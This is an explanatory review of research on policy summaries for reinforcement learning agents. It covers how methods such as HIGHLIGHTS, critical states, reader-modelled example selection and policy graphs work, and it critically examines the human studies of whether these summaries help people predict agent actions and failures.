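# Evidence on whether policy summaries help people predict agent behavior and anticipate failures

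## What policy summaries are and how researchers test them

A policy summary is a short account of how a trained computer agent behaves across many situations. It can be a few video clips, a list of example situations with the action the agent takes in each, a diagram, or a paragraph of text. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence began building these summaries in the late 2010s, mostly for agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The summaries are meant to give people some idea of what an agent will do, so that they can choose between two agents, work beside one, or decide when to take control from it. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, contrast summaries with the more common local explanations, which account for a single decision after the agent has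 made it. For an agent that recommends medical treatment, a local explanation gives the reasons for one prescription, while a summary shows what the agent would prescribe for a range of patients.

### An agent in a maze

The game Pacman can illustrate nearly all the terms needed here. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) used a version in which an ordinary pellet earns 10 points and a power pellet earns 50. Ghosts chase Pacman, but for a short time after eating a power pellet he can eat them for 200 points each. The *agent* is the program that steers Pacman. The *state* is the situation at one moment as the program represents it, such as the positions of Pacman, the ghosts and the remaining pellets. The *reward* is the points. The agent has at most four moves in each state, and its *policy* is the rule that picks one. A *trajectory* is a run of consecutive states together with the moves the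 agent made in them.

The *Q-value* of a move is the total future reward the agent expects if it makes that move now and follows its policy afterwards. Turning left may bring no immediate reward and still have a high Q-value, because the corridor ends at a power pellet with two ghosts close by. Agents usually give distant rewards less weight. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2019) gives the standard form, in which a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1. Q-values are estimates, and a poorly trained agent's can be badly wrong.

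In principle, a policy is a table that lists the agent's action in every state, but the table can be far too long for a person to read. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, built a toy manufacturing task in which a state records only which items the agent currently holds. With 30 items there are 2^30 states, or about 1.07 billion, and reading one row per second without stopping would take 34 years. Realistic agents have far more possible states. The Atari players that Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) trained in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* take in four stacked screens of 84 by 84 gray pixels, or 28,224 numbers per state. A self-driving car's state covers speed, weather, road conditions and distances, and Amir and colleagues note that even a very experienced driver has never considered many of the combinations.

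Amir and Amir object to having people watch the agent at work instead, because most of the footage is dull (their example is a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour) and viewers give up or stop paying attention before the informative moments. A performance statistic is quicker to take in but gives too little information. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, point out that a passenger who hears that a car has driven a million miles without an accident still has no way of knowing which situations it can't handle. A summary is a compromise that uses some rule to choose what to show the reader in a fixed amount of time.

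### Clips of important moments

HIGHLIGHTS, the algorithm that Amir and Amir introduced, spends the budget on moments where the choice of move matters most. It scores each state by the gap between the agent's best and worst options:

*I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)*

Here max and min range over the moves *a* available in state *s*. A driver approaching a highway exit would be in a high-scoring state because missing the exit means a long detour, while a turn in a city grid would score near zero because missing it makes little difference. The procedure below uses the settings from the Pacman experiments.

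1. The agent plays 50 simulated games, and the algorithm computes the importance of every state it passes through.
2. The summary has five places. While places are free, any state gets in. After that, a new state gets in only if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring state in the summary, whose clip then drops out.
3. Once a state gets in, the game runs on for 10 more states, and the algorithm saves the last 40 as the clip. The viewer thus sees the run-up and the immediate aftermath as well as the decision.
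4. For 50 states after each admission the algorithm considers no new candidate, which keeps clips from overlapping. (The price is that it can pass over a more important moment that follows closely on a chosen one.)

Important moments tend to look alike, and five clips of Pacman slipping past a ghost in the same corner teach a viewer little more than one. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant from the same paper, therefore compares each new state's importance only with that of the most similar state already in the summary. Similarity can be measured by, for instance, the distance between the two states' lists of features. If the new state is more important, its clip replaces the similar state's clip; otherwise the summary doesn't change. This makes a moderately important state that doesn't closely resemble others more likely to stay in the summary.

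Huber and colleagues adapted the method to work from a recording. They logged 10,000 steps of play, ranked the states by importance, and chose from the top of the list, skipping any state too similar to one already chosen or to the frames around it. Their summaries also had five clips, each showing a chosen state with 10 states on either side.

### Three ways to score importance

Everything in this procedure hangs on the importance score, and researchers don't agree on the formula. Besides best minus worst, Huber and colleagues use best minus second-best:

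*I(s) = max Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a)*

Huang and colleagues use best minus average, where |A| is the number of possible actions:

*I(s) = max Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σ Q(s, a)*

Two junctions in the maze illustrate why the choice matters, in a version of the game that also deducts points when a ghost catches Pacman. At the ghost junction, three corridors are safe and about equally good, while the fourth leads into a ghost, so the Q-values are 12, 11, 10 and −40. At the pellet junction, one corridor leads to a power pellet and the others lead to almost nothing, so the Q-values are 12, 2, 1 and 0. The average is −1.75 at the ghost junction and 3.75 at the pellet junction.

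| Importance score | Ghost junction (12, 11, 10, −40) | Pellet junction (12, 2, 1, 0) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 52 | 12 | Ghost junction |
| Best minus second-best | 1 | 10 | Pellet junction |
| Best minus average | 13.75 | 8.25 | Ghost junction |

If there is room for only one clip, the formulas select different junctions, and the better choice depends on what the viewer wants to know. The ghost junction is better for judging whether the agent avoids disasters. But a clip from there shows the agent entering one of three nearly interchangeable corridors, so it does little to help the viewer predict the agent's next move. A clip from the pellet junction is more useful for that because it shows a definite preference.

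Huber and colleagues abandoned best minus worst because Q-values for neglected actions are based on little experience and can be arbitrarily low. Their Atari agents chose among nine joystick actions, while Amir and Amir's had at most four, and two of their three agents clearly neglected certain actions. If the −40 at the ghost junction is an artifact of too little experience and the true value is 9, best minus worst falls from 52 to 3 and best minus average from 13.75 to 1.5, while best minus second-best stays at 1.

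Best minus second-best can also miss important states, because joystick actions overlap and in many states "left" and "up-left" are interchangeable. If the pellet junction had a fifth action that duplicated the best one, also worth 12, its score would drop from 10 to 0, even though a wrong turn would be just as harmful as before.

The Q-values come from the agent under examination, a problem that Amir and Amir acknowledge and that no choice of formula removes. If the agent never learned to avoid ghosts, its Q-values will have no large gap at the ghost junction, so its highlights may leave out the situation where it is about to fail.

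### Critical states

Huang and colleagues propose showing people a policy's *critical* states, which are those where it strongly prefers a few actions over all the others. Someone who knows the task can compare these states with their own sense of what matters. If a car's critical states leave out stopping at red lights, or include braking with plenty of space ahead, something has gone wrong in training.

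They give two definitions of a critical state. Under the first, a state is critical if its best-minus-average score, described above, exceeds a threshold. Many policies are probabilistic, and the second definition uses their *entropy*, which measures how evenly they divide probability among the actions. With four actions, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when the agent always takes the same action, to 2 bits, when all four are equally likely. A state is critical if the policy's entropy there is below a threshold.

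The two definitions can rank states differently. If an agent picks each action with probability proportional to *e* raised to that action's Q-value, the entropy is about 1.2 bits at the ghost junction and about 0.001 bits at the pellet junction, so low entropy picks out the pellet junction, while best minus average favors the ghost junction. Huang and colleagues found the Q-value version more reliable in practice, because a policy can learn to exploit quirks of its environment to appear more random than it is. They also trained their agents to act as randomly as possible wherever randomness barely lowers their reward. Ordinary training can produce a policy that is nearly deterministic everywhere, and the entropy definition would make every state critical for such a policy.

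To build a summary, they ran each driving policy for 10,000 steps, kept the most critical 10 percent of states, grouped those into ten clusters by similarity, and showed the most critical state from each cluster. Like the diversity rule in HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the clustering limits how many similar states appear in the summary.

Summaries can also include moments chosen for reasons other than importance. Sequeira and Gervasio pick out situations the agent meets very often or very rarely, situations where it is certain or uncertain what to do, and sequences in which it gets through a difficulty to reach a goal. They want viewers to learn an agent's limitations as well as its skills, and a summary of only high-stakes moments can favor one over the other.

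### Examples for a modeled reader, graphs and text

A different approach starts from the person at the other end. If the designer has a model of how a reader generalizes from examples, a computer can search for the examples from which that reader would learn the most. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, write the problem as choosing a set *T* of *k* state-action pairs that maximizes

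*ρ(π̂(T, M), π\*)*

where *π\** is the agent's true policy, *M* is the model of the reader, *π̂(T, M)* is the policy that such a reader would reconstruct from the examples, and *ρ* measures how similar the two policies are. Their modeled readers either infer the agent's reward and work out what an agent with that reward would do (inverse reinforcement learning), or predict an action by likeness to the examples, with no notion of a goal (imitation learning). The approach has an elegance that importance scores lack, since it optimizes for understanding directly. It also bets everything on *M* resembling real people.

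An *abstract policy graph* is a diagram instead of a set of examples. Topin and Veloso build one from a log of the agent's transitions, each recording a state, an action and the state that followed. They first discard transitions in which the logged action differs from what the current policy would do, and sort the rest into groups by action. Within each group they measure how much each yes-or-no feature of the state matters to the expected future reward. For a feature *f* the measure is

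*(q₀ − q₁) · √(p₀ p₁)*

where *q₀* and *q₁* are the average expected rewards in states where *f* is absent and present, and *p₀* and *p₁* are the shares of such states in the group. The algorithm splits whichever group has the most influential feature along that feature, and repeats until no feature anywhere exceeds a threshold. Each remaining group becomes a node. The arrow from one node to another carries the fraction of logged transitions that went that way.

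In their toy manufacturing task, the agent must make item 1, which uses up items 3 and 4, and making item 3 uses up another item 4. Item 2 is useless. There are eight unfinished states, depending on which of items 2, 3 and 4 the agent holds, and the agent loses one point for each step that leaves the job unfinished. Sorting the states by action gives three groups: make item 4, make item 3 and make item 1. But the "make item 4" group mixes states with and without an item 3 in hand. Those without it have an expected reward of −3 and those with it −1, so if the log covers both equally, the feature for holding item 3 scores 2 × 0.5 = 1 in magnitude. A threshold below 1 splits the group and produces a readable four-node chain that leaves out item 2: make item 4, make item 3, make another item 4, make item 1.

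The number of nodes also grows slowly. Topin and Veloso tested tasks from 32 states up to the billion-state version, and the graph grew less than proportionally to the number of items while the number of states grew exponentially. The compression loses detail in tasks with an element of chance, where an arrow's probability is an average over all the states in a node and may not exactly fit any of them. Later graphs are designed to be easier to read. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes CAPS, a 2022 method that attaches a plain-language sentence to each node and highlights the critical ones.

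Text can also replace the pictures. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) record 50 episodes of an agent moving through a small grid world, and a rule-based program puts every observation and action into words. They give the transcript to a language model (GPT-4 Turbo in their study) with a description of the task and instructions to summarize the policy. The model writes ten summaries. To pick one, they convert each into a list of numbers representing its meaning, compute the average of the ten, and take the summary fifth closest to it. Summaries near the average tend to be general, and distant ones focus on details.

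A text summary describes the pattern in an agent's behavior, while clips leave the viewer to find it. An unlucky choice of clips misleads by leaving things out. But every clip shows something the agent really did, while a language model can write a plausible sentence about the agent that is false.

### What participants have to do

To test whether policy summaries help, researchers show people a summary and then give them a task with a known answer. What people have to do varies considerably between tasks.

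The most direct test asks participants to predict what the agent will do next in a state that was not in the summary. Lage and colleagues asked for nine such predictions while the summary remained visible. If the agent goes left in most test states, a participant who always answers "left" would score well, so Lage and colleagues chose states across which the agent's actions were evenly spread. Amir and colleagues suggest scoring important states and common states separately, because a person might predict one kind well and the other badly.

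In an agent-choice test, participants see summaries of two agents and pick the one they would like to play on their behalf. Amir and Amir trained three Pacman players for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the players averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. The researchers hid the score from the clips and paid participants 10 cents for each correct choice. This comes close to a decision that a real user might face, but it is a coarse test because someone who couldn't predict any of an agent's moves can still identify the better agent from a single revealing clip. Another limitation, noted in *I Don't Think So* (2021), is that when an algorithm summarizes each agent separately, two agents of very different ability can look alike if they act similarly in their most important states.

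Goal recognition tasks test whether people can identify an agent's goal. Huber and colleagues trained one Pacman agent on the ordinary score, one with rewards only for power pellets, and one with an extra penalty of 100 for being eaten. Participants described each agent's strategy and selected, from a list of six objects, up to three that mattered most to it. Admoni and colleagues used a matching task in which participants read or watched a summary and then picked which of three 20-second videos showed the agent it described. Matching is easier to score, but participants can choose correctly based on a superficial resemblance.

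In failure identification tasks, participants say where an agent will go wrong. Sequeira and Gervasio asked people to judge an agent's limitations and when it might need adjusting. Huang and colleagues showed people particular moments of a game or a drive and asked whether they would take control from the agent. Participants could be wrong by intervening when the agent would have succeeded or by holding back when it would have failed. Someone who always takes control catches every failure, so a fair score also has to count needless interventions.

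Finally, researchers collect self-reports, in which people rate their confidence, trust, satisfaction or preference, usually on a scale of five or seven points. These ratings are common and easy to collect. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that they measure only users' opinions, not whether an explanation works for a given problem. Amir and colleagues see a better use for them in checking whether people who feel sure are more often right.

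### What a summary has to beat

A score means little without something to compare it with, and the comparisons in this literature differ widely in strength.

The minimum test of a summary is whether participants do better than chance. In Lage and colleagues' study, guessing would have scored 0.25 in a simulated HIV treatment task and 0.2 in a grid world. Guessing scores 0.5 when participants choose between two agents and about 0.33 when they choose among three videos. Participants who beat chance knew something, but they may have known it before they saw the summary. For example, anybody who has played Pacman expects the agent to run from ghosts. For this reason, Lage and colleagues left Pacman out of their human study and disguised the names of the disease, drugs and blood measurements in the HIV task.

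A no-summary control properly accounts for participants' prior knowledge. One group answers the same questions without any account of the agent's behavior, and the summary's contribution is how much higher the other group scores. This comparison is the most direct test of whether summaries help at all. Huang and colleagues came close to it in an experiment with the game Pong, where the baseline group learned only that the policy wins 95 percent of the time.

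Random summaries are a more common baseline. They have the same number and length of clips, but researchers sample the clips evenly from the agent's play, so common situations dominate. If a summary beats a random one, its selection rule helped, because the videos are otherwise equal. A tie is harder to interpret because both summaries may have helped a great deal, or neither may have helped. A single random draw can also happen to be excellent or useless, so Huber and colleagues made ten random summaries and divided them among participants.

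Amir and Amir also compared summaries with the first five clips of the agent's play, which imitate a user who watches from the start until time runs out. This baseline is easier to beat, because the opening may never reach the situations in which agents differ, and any method that draws on the whole run has an advantage. Huang and colleagues used a plain rollout of one minute of uninterrupted driving. A summary that beats this baseline works better than watching the agent briefly, which is what most people would otherwise do.

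Some studies compare only one kind of summary with another. Admoni and colleagues compared their text summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos, and *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compares a new way of summarizing teams with a baseline of abstract policy graphs, one per agent, shown side by side. These comparisons can show which method works better. Without a control group or at least a chance level, they can't show whether people who saw either summary understood the agents better than people who saw none.

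## Predicting an agent's actions from examples of its behavior

A summary made of examples covers perhaps a dozen situations, and the reader has to predict what the agent will do in all the others. The accuracy of these predictions depends on which examples the reader sees and how the reader extends them to new cases. Researchers who choose examples to suit the reader have mostly assumed that people either infer the agent's goal, as in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), or match new cases to the examples, as in imitation learning (IL). Other researchers have asked people to predict from text, graphs or collected data, or in unfamiliar starting states, but the experiments with examples test these two assumptions most directly.

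### Inferring a goal or matching cases

A reader who uses inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent is good at earning its reward and infers which rewards would explain its behavior. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) uses the example of a delivery robot that loses 1 point per action and an additional amount, unknown to the reader, whenever it enters mud. In one demonstration, the robot goes around a mud patch even though the detour takes two extra actions, so the mud penalty must be at least 2 points. Suppose that in another demonstration it goes through mud where the detour would take four extra actions. The penalty must then be at most 4 points. The true penalty is 3 points. From these two examples, the reader can predict that the robot will accept a detour of one or two extra actions and refuse one of four or more, even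 on maps that look very different from those in the summary.

Such a reader learns very little from most demonstrations. A robot crossing a map with no mud would take the same route whatever the penalty for mud. The informative demonstrations are those where a slightly different reward would have changed the agent's behavior. Lage and colleagues built their IRL summaries with an algorithm called SCOT (set cover optimal teaching), which turns the agent's demonstrations into constraints like "the mud penalty is at least 2" and looks for a small set of demonstrations that implies every constraint the full policy implies. They filled any remaining space in the summary with random trajectories.

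Many rewards can satisfy all the constraints, so a simulated reader needs a way to choose one. Lage and colleagues used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward whose policy would encounter each feature of the environment, such as a particular color of tile, as often as the demonstrated agent does. The method makes as few other assumptions as possible. The simulated reader then plans with that reward and predicts the actions in that plan.

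The IL reader in Lage and colleagues' simulations links all the states in a network, with stronger links between more similar states, and spreads the known actions along those links to states whose actions are unknown. For example, if a patient's blood tests closely resemble those of three patients who got drug A and only loosely resemble those of one who got drug B, the reader predicts drug A. The program builds a summary for this reader one state at a time, always adding the state that leaves the fewest wrong predictions among the states not yet shown.

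These procedures produce quite different summaries. The IL method picks single states from wherever they help most, while the IRL method picks runs of consecutive moves, which show where the agent is heading. A run of consecutive states may look redundant to someone matching cases, since neighboring states tend to be similar. If the summary shows only isolated moves, people trying to infer a goal may not be able to tell where those moves lead.

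### When a summary suits the wrong reader

To measure the harm from a mismatch, Lage and colleagues gave each kind of summary to each kind of simulated reader in three tasks. The first was a 9 by 9 grid of colored tiles, with five colors worth 100, 10, 0, −10 and −100 points. The second was a small Pacman board with one ghost and a single pellet, walled in on three sides. The third was a simulated HIV clinic, where the state consists of six blood measurements and the agent decides whether to give each of two drugs, so it has four possible actions. The summaries held 24 states in the grid and the clinic and 12 in Pacman, and the researchers averaged the results over 75 runs.

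When each reader was given the summary meant for it, the IL reader predicted more accurately than the IRL reader in the clinic and in Pacman, but less accurately in the grid. The grid suits IRL because five numbers, one per color, describe the agent's reward completely. The IL reader's input includes only the colors of a tile and its neighbors, which don't indicate the direction of a distant 100-point tile. Each reader nearly always did best with its own kind of summary, usually by a wide margin.

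There were two exceptions. In Pacman, the IRL reader did about as well with the IL summary as with the IRL summary. In the clinic, an IL reader given a summary made of four-step trajectories mispredicted many actions, but the policy it reconstructed earned nearly as much reward as the agent's. This is possible because prediction accuracy counts every error equally, including those that don't affect the patient.

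Earlier simulations in *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) make the rule look less strict. Every mismatched summary again failed in the grid, but in Pacman and the clinic some worked better than others. IRL summaries made of short trajectories worked better for the IL reader than those made of four-step trajectories, perhaps because dividing a fixed number of states into shorter trajectories can cover more separate situations. So a designer who doesn't know how people will reason can, in some tasks, choose a summary that partly tolerates a mismatch, but in a task like the grid the summary has to match their reasoning.

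Work on the IRL side has continued. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), in *ToM4AI 2025*, a volume of workshop papers, include a proposal by Moumita Choudhury, Shuwa Miura and Shlomo Zilberstein for choosing examples according to what the reader already believes. Their simulated reader knows how the environment works but not the agent's reward, and holds a probability distribution over possible rewards, which Bayesian IRL updates after each demonstration. The program scores a move *a* in state *s* by

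*P(a | s, R\*) / average of P(a | s, R)*

where *R\** is the agent's true reward and the average runs over rewards *R* drawn from the reader's current beliefs. Each probability comes from the Q-values under the reward in question, with better moves more probable. If the true reward makes a left turn 90 percent likely and the reader would have given it 30 percent, the move scores 3. If the reader already expected it at 90 percent, it scores 1 and would waste space in the summary. The program then plans a whole demonstration that collects as much of this score as possible, in the way that an ordinary agent collects reward.

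Earlier methods of this kind choose among a fixed list of candidate rewards or policies. The list has to include the true one, and computing time grows with its length. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein propose a method that doesn't need such a list. In a toy grid with three goals, it moved a simulated reader's beliefs closer to the true rewards than ordinary demonstrations did. They didn't test the method on people and name human studies as future work. Such studies matter because a more accurate belief about the agent's reward doesn't help someone who predicts by matching new situations to examples they have seen.

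### People predicting treatments and moves

Lage and colleagues then tested 147 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They assigned each person to either the HIV clinic or the grid, with either an IL or an IRL summary. Participants first had to pass a quiz on the instructions. They then made three practice predictions and nine that counted, choosing the agent's action from a menu, and earned a bonus of up to a dollar for accuracy. Finally, they described how they had made their decisions. One researcher sorted these descriptions into IL, IRL and unclear, and another checked the sorting.

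The clinic summaries showed 12 states as bar charts of the six blood measurements, with the agent's treatment written above. The IL version showed states from separate patients, and the IRL version showed three-step trajectories. In the grid, participants saw the whole board with arrows on 24 tiles and had to predict tiles on that same board.

The same nine test states also went to the simulated readers, so the scores are directly comparable:

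| Task and summary | Simulated IL reader | Simulated IRL reader | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV clinic, IL summary | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| HIV clinic, IRL summary | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Grid, IL summary | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Grid, IRL summary | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

In the clinic, people behaved much as the simulated IL reader did. When describing their approach, 78 percent of participants said they had compared the new patient's bars with the examples, while only one described what a treatment was for and another wrote, "I basically gave up." Participants who saw the IL summary scored 0.45, compared with 0.33 for those who saw the IRL summary. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001) but amounted to about one more correct answer out of nine.

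The researchers also picked test states where the choice of summary made a large difference. Over all states outside the summary, the simulated IL reader scored 0.89 with the IL summary and 0.76 with the IRL summary, a gap of 13 points. On the nine test states, the gap was 34 points. Testing where the effect should be large is reasonable, but the benefit to people across ordinary patients would probably be smaller than the 12 points found in the experiment.

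In the grid, the kind of summary made no significant difference (0.38 and 0.37, p = 0.24), although the simulations had predicted a very large one. Participants there reasoned in more varied ways. About 27 percent described inferring a goal, 15 percent described matching cases, and the rest gave explanations too vague to classify, such as following a gut feeling.

A mix of IRL and IL readers probably does not explain the tie. An even mix could produce roughly equal averages, because each summary would help one half and hurt the other. But the people who inferred a goal should then have done far better with the IRL summary, since the simulated IRL reader scored 1.00 with it and 0.22 with the other. Lage and colleagues found no such difference among these participants. There were only 20 of them, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but one as large as the simulations predicted should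 have been visible.

In the grid, scores did differ by whether people had worked out the goal. The 20 who described goal-based reasoning averaged 0.66, and the 11 who described matching cases averaged 0.27, barely above guessing. Several of the 20 said that the agent takes the shortest route to the nearest blue square and stops there. Eight of them had seen the IL summary, from which the simulated IRL reader could recover almost nothing. People may expect agents to have simple goals, so that a few arrows and a "stop" on blue are enough for a good guess.

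Teaching people to think in terms of goals would not necessarily raise their scores from 0.27 to 0.66. Participants described their reasoning after making the predictions, and anyone who had noticed the blue squares would both predict well and mention them. Careful participants may also have been more likely to do both. The comparison suggests that in this task a summary succeeds if it conveys the goal, and neither kind of summary conveyed it to most of the people who saw it.

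People scored well below simulated readers given matching summaries. Some of the shortfall comes from attention and effort, but people also used the wrong features, whereas a simulated reader uses exactly the features its designer supplies. Lage and colleagues told participants in the grid task that the agent navigates only by tile color, but some still described it as heading for the center of the screen or copied the direction of nearby arrows. In the clinic task, some participants compared the absolute heights of the bars and others compared the overall shape of the chart. Using other features may also have protected people from the worst effects of mismatched summaries. In the grid task, simulated readers with mismatched summaries scored 0.11 and 0.22, at or near chance, and people's average scores never fell that low.

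Lage and colleagues describe all four scores as much higher than guessing, which overstates the 0.33 in the clinic. They had no group that predicted without a summary and none that saw randomly chosen examples. The lack of a no-summary group matters less in the clinic, where the drugs were disguised and the blood tests unlabeled, so a person without examples could hardly do better than guess. It is harder to say how well a person could predict the agent's actions in the grid from the board alone. Random examples would have been the more demanding comparison in both tasks, since people might have matched cases just as well with twelve randomly chosen patients as with twelve chosen by an algorithm. Each condition also used a single summary and the same nine test states, so the advantage of IL in the clinic comes from comparing only one pair of summaries.

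### Choosing a car's path from four

The idea of selecting examples for an IRL reader came from earlier work on self-driving cars, and that work did include random examples. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) wanted passengers to be able to anticipate how a car would drive in traffic they had never seen it handle. Their simulated car weighs five factors: distance from other cars, acceleration, deviation from its initial speed, turning, and progress toward its goal. They set the weights so that the car isn't especially cautious about getting close to others.

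Each scene has three lanes and one other car. In merging scenes, the car has to move into the other car's lane, and it either speeds up and cuts in ahead or slows down and goes in behind. When the other car is in front, the car follows or passes it. When the other car is close behind, the car changes lanes or speeds up. In the remaining scenes, the other car is never in the way, so a passenger would learn almost nothing about the car's priorities from them. These make up two thirds of the possible scenes (14,144 of 21,216), according to *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (Huang, 2019), a dissertation that retells the experiments.

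A perfect IRL reader would need only one example. Given the right scene, every alternative set of weights would have produced a path at least slightly different from the one the car took, and the reader could eliminate all of them at once. Huang and colleagues doubted that people could notice such small differences. They therefore modeled readers whose inference is approximate, using a distance *d* between the path the reader saw and the path that a car with candidate weights θ would have taken in the same scene. One type of approximate reader discards θ if *d* exceeds a threshold and otherwise keeps it. Another never discards anything but lowers the probability of θ in proportion to

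*exp(−λ · d)*

where λ sets how severely the reader punishes a mismatch. Distance could mean the difference in reward between the two paths, the average physical distance between them, or just whether they follow the same strategy (cutting in ahead, say, as opposed to going in behind). Since the type of reader makes no difference in the strategy version, this gave five approximate models in addition to the exact one.

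For each model of a reader, the program chose up to ten examples, always adding the scene that most increased that reader's belief in the true weights. Huang and colleagues then tried every sequence of examples on every simulated reader. Sequences based on physical distance worked reasonably well across different readers. The perfect reader could learn the true weights from a random sequence, but the approximate readers learned almost nothing from it.

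For the main experiment, Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people and kept the 161 who could say at the end what the car's two possible goals were. Each person watched the examples chosen for one of the six models. They then saw six new scenes with four possible paths each, picked the path that best fitted the car's driving style, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The score for a scene was the confidence rating if the choice was right and minus the rating if it was wrong. Someone who guessed every time with a confidence of 4 would average −2, because three guesses in four would be wrong. This measure rewards people for recognizing when they are unsure, but it mixes accuracy with how confident people tend to be. Huang and colleagues say the results for accuracy alone were similar.

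As the simulations had suggested, people did best with examples chosen for a reader who discards candidates according to physical distance. They did significantly better than with the single example chosen for a perfect reader (p = 0.025). This is fair evidence against modeling people as perfect reasoners, but weaker evidence for this particular alternative, because the researchers picked the best of five models after seeing the scores and compared only that one with the perfect-reader model. The differences among the approximate models were marginal (p = 0.07 for the choice of distance), and with most of them people did little better than with the perfect-reader model, despite seeing more examples.

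For a tougher comparison they recruited another 33 people, kept 28, and showed them eight scenes chosen at random, as though they had simply ridden along. Eight was the largest number of examples that any other group had seen. To avoid a lucky or unlucky draw, the researchers generated 1,000 random sequences, ranked them by how much they would teach a perfect reader, and took the one in the middle. (This precaution may not have done much. A random sequence had already taught the simulated perfect reader everything, so a great many of the 1,000 were probably tied.)

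People shown the best model's examples scored higher than people shown random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). With about thirty people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. In the simulations, however, random examples were nearly worthless to every approximate reader, and the experiment would probably have detected a gap that large between the human groups. People shown the perfect-reader model's single example appeared to do worse than those shown random driving.

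### Covering both strategies

In their existing data, Huang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.03) between the number of examples a group saw and its performance. This rules out the simple explanation that some groups did better because they saw more examples. It doesn't show that extra examples are useless in general, because the researchers never varied the number independently of the selection method.

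Participants' predictions depended heavily on which of the car's strategies they had seen. They did well on a test scene if their examples had included the strategy the car used there. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than if they had seen no example of that kind of scene. People who had seen the car cut in ahead of others but never wait tended to conclude that it always cuts in.

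To measure this, Huang and colleagues counted "helpful" examples for each strategy. The count is the number of examples that show the strategy or, if there are none, minus the number that show its opposite. A group that saw three merges ahead of the other car and none behind it would get +3 for the test scene where the car merges ahead and −3 for the one where it merges behind. This count correlated with performance at 0.83. That high correlation needs some discounting because the researchers designed the measure to fit a pattern they had already noticed, then computed the correlation from the same data. They also used group averages, which are much less noisy than individual scores.

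People differed most clearly from the simulated readers when one-sided examples misled them. An additional example can't harm the simulated readers who discard candidates, because it can only eliminate wrong weights. Real people did worse with one-sided examples than with none. Their error looks much more like case matching than goal inference, as if they expected the car to cut in because the new scene resembled one in which it had. An ideal goal-inferring reader would have asked whether the gap was as large and the other car as fast. Huang and colleagues didn't model an IL reader, but the clinic results make it plausible that many of their participants reasoned like one.

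They responded by adding coverage to the selection rule. The program still picks examples for the best reader model first. Once further examples would barely improve the modeled reader's beliefs, it adds scenes until the summary contains every strategy. They tested this rule on new participants, along with one that picked one random scene for each of the eight combinations of scene type and strategy. They kept 53 of the 63 recruits.

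| Examples compared with plain random ones | p-value |
|---|---|
| Best reader model | 0.23 |
| Random, with every strategy covered | 0.159 |
| Best reader model, with every strategy covered | 0.049 |

Only the combination did significantly better than the random baseline, and only just (p = 0.049). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't correct for multiple tests. A simple correction for the three comparisons in the table would raise the p-value to about 0.15. The groups were also recruited in separate rounds rather than randomly assigned at one time, which weakens the comparison.

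The researchers conclude that both ingredients are necessary because neither was enough alone, but the p-values don't establish that. One comparison fell just under 0.05 and the other was at 0.159, which is compatible with the two sets of examples being about equally good, and the researchers don't report a direct test between them. Covering the strategies may account for most of the benefit, with the model of the reader adding little.

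They report their overall test of coverage, which pools all four groups, as F(1,107) = 1.82 with p = .07, and the dissertation repeats those figures. But an F of 1.82 with those degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about .18. If 1.82 is really a t value, .07 is correct. Depending on which number is the misprint, coverage had either a marginal effect across the four groups or no detectable one. The case for coverage is still reasonable, because the correlation and the harm from one-sided examples both support it, but it rests mostly on patterns the researchers found after the fact.

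Huang, Held and colleagues (2019) conclude in a longer journal version, *Enabling robots to communicate their objectives*, that their candidate models don't fully capture how people extrapolate from examples, and they propose a stronger model.

### Making examples easier to learn from

Lee and colleagues kept the assumption that people infer goals but changed how the examples teach those goals. SCOT deliberately chooses demonstrations that are close calls, and someone who reasoned perfectly would need only a handful. They suspected that the most informative demonstrations are also the hardest for a person to interpret, so they showed people less informative ones first, a technique that teachers call scaffolding. They also removed clutter, such as mud patches nowhere near the robot's route, and made consecutive demonstrations look alike except for the one change that altered the robot's behavior.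 For example, a viewer might see the robot go straight to its destination, and then see it go around a new obstacle on the same map.

In two user studies, the cleaner and better-matched demonstrations improved people's predictions on difficult tests. Scaffolding had no strong effect. The studies compared versions of a computer-selected summary, so they can show that presentation matters, but not how much any version would improve on ordinary footage of the robot.

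The IRL account of readers also had one of its better results with people in these studies. Lee and colleagues used it to predict which test questions would be hard. They expected a behavior to be harder to predict the more it would reveal about the robot's reward if shown in a summary. With a mud cost of 3, it is easy to guess that the robot will refuse a detour of twenty actions, but predicting whether it will take a detour of two requires a fairly exact idea of the cost. People's accuracy and confidence both fell as this measure of difficulty rose. IRL can therefore help identify which predictions people will get wrong, even where it describes their reasoning poorly.

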